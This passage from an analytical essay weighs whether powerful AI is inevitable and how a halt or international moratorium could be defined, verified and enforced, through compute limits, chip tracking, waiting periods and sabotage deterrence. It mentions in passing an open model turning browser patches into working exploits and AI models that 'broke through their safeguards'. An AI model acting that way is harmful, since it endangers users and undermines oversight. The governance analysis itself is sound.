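Even if each actor is unlikely to build powerful AI, it can be likely that at least one will. If each of five actors independently has a 10 per cent chance of building it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. With twenty actors, it is 88 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly chance that somebody builds it compounds to 79 per cent over thirty years.

But AI developers don't decide independently. They buy chips from the same few suppliers, raise money from many of the same investors and answer to a small number of governments. They also read each other's research and hire each other's staff. In a hypothetical case with twenty actors, there is an even chance that chip controls stop everyone from building powerful AI, and each actor has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the controls fail. Each actor's overall chance is then 10 per cent, but the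 chance that at least one builds it is 49 per cent, compared with 88 per cent if the actors were independent. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether the controls hold, and adding more actors makes little difference.

A shared cause can also make every developer more likely to build powerful AI. A discovery could make it cheap for all of them to build, and a halt by the leaders would give the others a chance to build it first.

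Borretti doubts that powerful AI is inevitable because its development is so centralised. He counts only two true frontier companies, both in the same city, and says they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push AI slightly further. This is a good argument against the claim that many people could build powerful AI now, but he leaves out some serious competitors. Epoch AI tracks strong models from at least nine American and Chinese developers. His argument also depends on present costs and would weaken if they fell.

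### When motives vary

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

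That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Most care a good deal about money, status and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

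If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, the few people willing to cause mass destruction would be enough to ruin the world. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a single person could cause a catastrophe with the most destructive ones.

Few organisations can build powerful AI so far, so it is closer to another of Bostrom's cases, in which a few powerful actors with ordinary motives have reasons to take a terrible risk. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Hitler. As the cost of building AI falls, the danger could become more like the earlier example. An agreement among a few governments might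 restrain a handful of large laboratories, but it couldn't by itself contain a technology that any small group could build.

Bostrom thinks a world with such a technology might need constant surveillance of everyone. He describes a collar with cameras and microphones for every person on Earth, which would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he regards the hypothesis as an open question. Even so, his argument gives anyone who wants to hold back powerful AI a reason to act while it is still expensive to build.

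### How fast the price falls

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $37 million in three years and $4 million in five. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The range makes a huge difference after a few years:

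| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after three years | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | $168 million | $51 million |
| 3 times | $37 million | $4 million |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | $7 million | $240,000 |

Comparisons of individual models can show even steeper falls. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and training it took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 calculations. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150 and took perhaps eleven times as many. But the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot may have saved compute by learning from models that other companies had already paid to develop.

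Meanwhile, the cost of staying at the frontier has been rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. So although the number of organisations that can reach any fixed level of AI grows quickly, the number that can afford to go further may not grow at all.

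The timing of a halt therefore matters for powerful AI. If the leaders built it and then stopped, hundreds of organisations might be able to afford to build a copy within a few years. If they stopped beforehand, nobody would have a proven method to repeat, and the first builder would have to pay for the failed experiments as well as the final training run. Those experiments take most of the compute that AI companies use for development.

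### What followers get from leaders

A developer months behind the leaders may depend on them for much of its progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them.

Developers with less compute could invent better methods, but companies with plenty of it can test more ideas and pay researchers more. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including the basic design of modern language models and the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

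Followers could also copy the leaders' methods. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, though DeepMind had published limited information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But the leaders can copy their followers too, especially when followers publish their models, so copying does less to close the gap than it might seem.

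The most useful shortcut is distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It works less well when the new model is much smaller than the one it learns from. On a set of competition maths problems, DeepSeek's R1 scored 80 per cent, a model with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 scored 73 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 per cent.

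Copying and distillation can help a follower catch up with the leaders, but only new ideas or more compute can take it further. If the leaders stopped, their followers would probably reach today's frontier and then have nobody left to learn from. They would get there more slowly if the leaders also withdrew their best models from sale.

### How far behind are open models?

Followers can also start from an open-weight model instead of repeating its training. Measures of how far such models trail the best closed ones range from about four to ten months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of about three months in October 2025.

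The lag seems longer in cyber attacks, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but four to six on public ones. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, so the longer gap is probably more accurate. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to keep trailing closed ones but warns that a single figure doesn't show which abilities they lack.

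The British institute AISI regards the risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" when an open-weight model has dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. In 2025, models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip were catching up with the most advanced models within a year.

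Building a stronger model is much harder than running a strong one. A hobbyist can modify GLM-5.3 but would need far more compute to train its successor. Open models help would-be builders mainly by writing code and suggesting experiments, and this help will matter more as the models get better at research.

### Who has the chips?

The supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated than the knowledge of how to use them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest features, and three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the fast memory the chips need.

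Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate misses some owners, so the five companies' true share may be lower.

China is the most likely place for someone to build outside this system, but it is short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei's chip production grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's. The Council wants to keep export controls, but Epoch AI also finds a large gap.

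Huawei has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which cost about $6.4 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7 per cent of that of the largest American site. If it ran at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, it could repeat GPT-5's estimated training run in less than a month. A shortage of chips therefore wouldn't stop a determined Chinese developer from matching the best models of 2025, but it would make it much harder to run the many large experiments needed to surpass those of 2026.

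The effect of a halt depends as much on who stops as on how many chips there are. Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped voluntarily, the cloud companies that own many of the chips they use could rent them to somebody else, and researchers who disagreed with the halt could change employers. An American law that covered every developer and data centre in the country would prevent most of the world's AI compute from being used to build powerful AI, at least while the government enforced it.

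### What a halt would buy

For a rough estimate, suppose the leaders would build powerful AI in three years at their present speed. If they stopped now, their followers would first have to catch up, which would take as long as the present lag at their usual pace. The followers would then have to make the remaining three years' worth of progress themselves.

| Assumptions | Present lag | Followers' speed beyond the frontier | Powerful AI arrives after | Delay |
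|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 4 months | Same as the leaders' | 3 years 4 months | 4 months |
| Middle | 7 months | Half | 6 years 7 months | 3 years 7 months |
| Optimistic | 10 months | A quarter | 12 years 10 months | 9 years 10 months |

The followers' present lag, which people argue about most, has little effect on the total delay. Nearly all the extra delay in the lower rows comes from the followers' speed once they have nobody to copy, and nobody has measured that speed. They might go as fast as the leaders did if they inherited the leaders' investors, staff and rented chips, or if AI systems were doing most of the research. They could be much slower if they had a tenth of the compute and no one to learn from.

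A voluntary halt by OpenAI and Anthropic alone would probably delay powerful AI by only months, because Google and others are close behind and have plenty of chips. If every American developer stopped but China kept going with the chips it has, the delay might be a few years. If China stopped too, the remaining developers would have little money or compute by comparison, and the delay might be more than ten years.

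The delay could be useful even if someone eventually builds powerful AI. Bostrom argues that protective technologies should ideally arrive before the dangers they protect against. A few years might be long enough to find better ways of controlling AI, provided safety research could continue during the halt.

If computing capacity keeps growing during a temporary halt, developers can make up some of the lost time afterward. Epoch AI reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year before November 2026. At that rate, developers would have about 18 times as much compute after a three-year halt as they had before it. If ordinary progress combines this growth with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the extra compute is equal to about 1.4 years of progress. If developers could use it all at once, the halt would delay powerful AI by only about 1.6 years. If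 research on efficiency had also continued, the halt would cause hardly any delay after it ended.

Such a jump could be dangerous as well as fast, because developers might skip the intermediate systems whose failures would have warned them. Developers would need time to learn to use so much new hardware, and they might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models with them. But they also need chips to run their existing models for customers. To prevent a stockpile, a halt would have to slow the growth of that business too, or keep the new chips from being used for training.

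## What would it take to stop everyone?

A halt by the leading developers would leave everyone else free to continue, so it wouldn't overturn the third premise of the inevitability claim, that nothing stops the builder. To do that, governments would have to bind everyone who could build powerful AI. They would need a limit they can define, a way to detect anyone who exceeds it, a response severe enough to deter violations, and enough states that want to enforce it.

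### Drawing the line

The simplest limit is on the compute used to train a model. Regulators can calculate this compute before training begins from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run. In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement that includes such a limit. Member states would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those of more than 10^22. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came close to matching GPT-5, took nearly six times the permitted maximum.

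A fixed limit on compute gets looser as developers learn to do more with each calculation. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer could legally match Kimi K2.5 about 20 months after its release. It would take 13 months if the halving time were five months, and almost three years if it were fourteen months.

The limit could still work for a while, because it is far below the compute used for today's frontier models. Suppose powerful AI would take 10^27 calculations with today's methods. Developers would have to become a thousand times as efficient to build it legally, which would take a little over six years if efficiency tripled every year. But nobody knows how much compute powerful AI would take, and a single discovery could provide much of that gain in efficiency. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence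 closer or makes cheating harder to detect. They think their agreement would work if governments adopted it today, but that new methods could weaken it.

Another way to draw the line is to measure the model itself. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this on the company's behalf in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Developers train language models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how badly a model does this on text it wasn't trained on. OpenAI averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then removes the minus sign. The result is the log-perplexity, which would be 0 for a perfect predictor.

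The scores below come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The last column converts each score into the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
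| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. They might first have to replace their current monitoring method, which is reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He also didn't say who would check that developers had met the condition for going below it.

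Perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models, most of which came from later stages of training.

Developers also can't compare their scores yet, because OpenAI tests its models on its own private code and each company splits text into tokens differently. An outside body could solve much of this by keeping a secret test text and scoring every model per character. Deciding where to set the limit would be harder, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI doesn't know which abilities to expect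 between 0.68 and 0.70, and may not be testing for them.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating AI models like aircraft, with compulsory testing above a compute threshold and a government agency that could block unsafe releases. By the end of November he also wanted regulators to be able to block training when a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute but hasn't said what the thresholds should be, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Hours after his essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar series of capability levels, in which a company would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of each level before moving to the next. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)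 notes that they didn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that approving models case by case will fail. They argue that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies could carry on as before with official approval, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Regulators also can't test a model until it at least partly exists, though they can count chips before a training run. By the time they test it, the developer may already have the model they wanted to prevent, and someone could steal it.

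### Slowing the loop

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a developer couldn't use it to help build future frontier models, except for safety work. The regulator could extend the wait. If each generation of AI needs the previous one's help, there could be at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, however fast the systems work.

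A short wait between generations of AI would matter a great deal if AI could otherwise build its own successor in a week. It would matter much less at the current pace, when developers already take months over each generation, and it wouldn't limit how much better each generation could be. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a wait of about nine months, which would allow little more than one generation a year.

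The exemption for safety work is also a weak point, because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version of the rule on itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which of its own work counts as safety.

Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would also have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, so any company that disguised capability research as safety work would be giving it to its rivals. In Gan's model of three labs, cutting research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of compute lengthened the takeoff from 18 months to 30, so a rule this strict could add a year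 or more.

They would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would reward companies for finding safer methods. But 1 per cent a month adds up to 11 per cent over a year, and different assessors' estimates of the same model's risk could easily differ by a factor of ten.

Drawing a line between safe and dangerous AI work is technically hard mostly because the line has to let safe progress through. A government willing to stop harmless work too could require companies to use all their compute for customers. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could impose such a pause on its own companies with almost no preparation. So far, the obstacle to this kind of pause is political, while a more precise line also faces technical problems.

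### Detecting those who cross it

Within one country, detecting violations depends mainly on access to companies' records and staff. Auditors can check a company's account of its work against its electricity bills, chip purchases and computer logs, and staff can report what those records don't show. Companies' written reports are less reliable. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping a separate policy. He doubts regulators could design a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

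Most proposals for an agreement between countries start with the chips. Manufacturers would register every advanced chip and owners would report each sale, so that inspectors could check whether the chips were where they should be. Timing a chip's reply to a signal can help to verify its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software for this purpose. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a feature of this kind. It is one of three export-control bills that Amodei has asked Congress to pass, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Registering new chips is easier than registering the millions of older ones that companies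 already own, some of which smugglers have moved.

Scher and colleagues propose requiring anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to move their chips to a monitored site. The table shows why the limit is so low. Its figures are based on each H100 doing 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical speed.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Time to reach the limit of 10^24 calculations | Time to get the same capability after efficiency has tripled three times |
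|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Under 3 hours |
| 81,000 (Huawei's site at Horinger) | 9 hours | 20 minutes |

An inspector who visited a large data centre every three months could miss dozens of illegal training runs, so inspectors would need equipment that monitors the chips continuously. One method is to record samples of the data passing between chips, then repeat some of the calculations on a trusted computer to check that the owner described them honestly. Another is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas serving customers does not. That difference is shrinking because a model spends much of its time in reinforcement learning producing answers, which makes the computers' activity look much like serving customers.

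Most of this equipment isn't ready. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND described six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers had yet to build many of the devices or test them against determined cheats. A somewhat more optimistic 2025 study by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford found that states could verify many possible agreements without any speculative breakthrough, though some would need years of development. In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues still wrote that the lack of verification could make a moratorium unworkable even if it served every state's interests.

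Several imperfect detection methods can add up to a good one. If six methods each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88 per cent. But if they all started from the same list of data centres, they could all miss a site that wasn't on it.

Forbidden research would be the hardest thing to detect, because a researcher can work out a more efficient training method on paper and try it on a handful of chips. Inspectors would miss a lot of it, though they could interview scientists and notice when well-known ones stopped publishing, as Soviet physicists did with their American colleagues during the Second World War.

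More money and a few years would probably solve much of the technical problem of monitoring data centres. The political problem is getting governments to let foreign inspectors use the monitoring equipment. Data centres hold companies' trade secrets and may run military software, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to open them to inspectors.

### Making it costly to cross

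Governments can already punish a company on their own territory by fining it, prosecuting its managers or cutting off its electricity. A frontier developer can't hide its data centres or quickly move them abroad, so a law that officials were willing to enforce would be a powerful deterrent.

States are harder to punish. Few companies can make advanced chips, so members of an agreement could refuse to supply them to any country that stayed outside it. This would work well against most countries but less well against China, which makes some of its own chips. Scher and colleagues want China to be one of the two leaders of their coalition. Their draft agreement would let members respond to a dangerous project with anything from sanctions to disabling the hardware.

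In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states might deter one another without a treaty. If one state seemed about to gain total dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and cyberattacks that quietly spoiled training runs, and eventually bomb the data centres. Since every state knows this, none should try. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They advised governments to build data centres far from cities and to be clear about how they would escalate, so that sabotage didn't lead to war.

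This idea is appealing because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other or let inspectors in. But a state has to know when to strike. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem, because spies could miss the signs of a breakthrough or see signs that weren't there. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, while a state that relied on sabotage would have to attack first, based on a guess about a rival's progress.

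The threat also has to be believable. If a government thinks nuclear war would be as bad as permanent subjugation, it should bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centre only if doing nothing is more likely to lead to subjugation than bombing is to lead to nuclear war, and it may never be sure of that. Cyberattacks are a more credible threat because they are cheaper and easier to deny, but the victim can restore its files and start again. Bombing can also fail to end a programme, as when Iraq set up a larger and better hidden nuclear programme after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981.

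A defender can reply that even the possibility of sabotage gives a leader some reason to hold back. This is plausible for an openly announced rush to build superintelligence. It is less plausible for ordinary commercial progress that reaches superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. The threat of sabotage also makes inspection harder. An inspector's list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets, so states that feared sabotage would have good reason to bury their computers and keep inspectors out.

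The means of sabotage already exist, so the weakness of relying on it is political. Nobody knows whether a government would carry out the threat or how its rival would respond.

### Who wants a limit?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political opponents such as the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. But they didn't have to agree on how to measure superintelligence, who would enforce the ban, or whether the United States should stop if China refused.

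Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, attacked the idea on that last point, saying that a moratorium in one country would give China "an enormous advantage". That objection doesn't apply to an agreement that includes China.

The Future of Life Institute's own poll of American adults, published with the statement, found that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI for now. They thought either that it should wait until it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible. A Reuters/Ipsos poll pointed the same way, according to Roussel and colleagues, and in 2023 about 60 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause.

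The wording makes agreement easy, since hardly anyone wants a product before it is safe. A person could give either answer without having to consider China taking the lead or the loss of new medicines. The polls are good evidence that the public would not be hostile to a ban, but they don't show how many people would vote for one or accept its downsides.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, after AI models from several companies broke through their safeguards. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and The Straits Times reports that some lawmakers are discussing a new Senate committee on AI. President Trump still opposes broad restrictions.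 Unless he changes his mind, a bill would need two-thirds of both houses to become law before he leaves office in January 2029.

Trump's own policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it, and it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Altman hopes that companies can use the accord to discuss common limits, but no other developer is known to have accepted Pachocki's limits.

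The companies' lobbying doesn't always match their essays. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI says that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was a draft from October. He says it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. UA.News reports that one of Anthropic's lobbyists later promised to revise the draft. Amodei now says that passing a strong law will be one of his top priorities, and the bills Anthropic supports in 2027 will be a good test of that.

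The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and report incidents, but by early December 2026 neither had publicly proposed a limit on how powerful AI may become. An agreement wouldn't need every country at first, because the two of them and the few places that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could restrict almost everyone else. Lifland and colleagues think an American law could come before a treaty, because it would leave Chinese developers with weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

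People who want a complete stop are often less pessimistic about politics than one might expect. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the main obstacle is that world leaders don't see the danger, and that stopping might not be very hard once they do. Events in 2026 partly support this. Within eleven weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, the White House had an accord with the companies and an agreement to talk with China. But neither restricts what anyone may build. The attack also did limited damage, so we can't tell how leaders would react to something much worse.

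### What a moratorium would cost

Many people oppose a moratorium even if it is possible. About 60 million people die every year, and powerful AI might eventually prevent many of those deaths. If it would prevent 5 per cent of them, each year of delay means 3 million more deaths. Powerful AI could also make people much richer. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom compares building it to a risky operation for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die without an advance of this kind.

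Powerful AI also puts lives at risk, so we can compare that risk with the lives lost to delay. Saving 3 million of the 8 billion people now alive is worth the same as lowering the chance that everybody dies by about 0.04 percentage points. Even if powerful AI would end all death at once, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered that chance by more than 0.75 points. Counting future generations as well would greatly strengthen the case for waiting. Whether to delay therefore depends on how much safer a year would make us. People who expect safety research to make good progress in that time should want the delay, but those who think researchers can learn to control powerful AI only by building it should not.

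A moratorium also wouldn't take away the AI that people already have. Scher and colleagues would keep current, safe applications available. Some of the lost time could be made up elsewhere, for example in drug approval. Amodei writes that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years going through regulators, and proposes reforms to speed this up. If those reforms saved two years, a drug delayed by a two-year pause would reach patients as early as it would have with neither the pause nor the reforms.

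Another objection is that whoever enforces the limit would become dangerously powerful. An agency that can block a training run could favour a friendly company, and a government could ban powerful AI for everyone else while secretly building it for its own army. Amodei would restrict the power to block releases to four named dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Simple rules would help more, because an official can distort a judgement about whether one model is safe enough more easily than a single compute limit that applies to everyone. The simplest limits would therefore be the hardest for a government to abuse, although they would also block the largest amount of harmless research. Without a limit, a race could also leave one company or government with far more power than any regulator would have.

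Enforcement would also require surveillance. At first this would cover data centres and their staff, and would be no more intrusive than the monitoring of banks and nuclear plants. But if training efficiency tripled every year for five years, a single H100 could then train a model as capable as one at today's proposed limit in about four months. Preventing that would mean monitoring offices and perhaps homes. Supporters of a temporary moratorium can avoid most of this by ending it within a few years. Supporters of a permanent one would have to suppress research as well, or accept something closer to the constant monitoring that Bostrom described.

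Finally, a ban might stop only the honest. A government that cheated would have no open competitors and could gain an enormous advantage, so cheating would become more tempting as others complied. But a secret project would need a lot of hardware. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would take about five years to repeat GPT-5's estimated training run, and that would only get it to the frontier of 2025. A site with 100,000 could do it in under three weeks, but would use as much electricity as a small city, which is difficult to hide from satellites and grid operators. If efficiency tripled every year, however, after three years the smaller site would need only ten weeks. The risk of secret projects is therefore a weak objection to a short moratorium, but a much stronger one to a long moratorium that doesn't also slow research.
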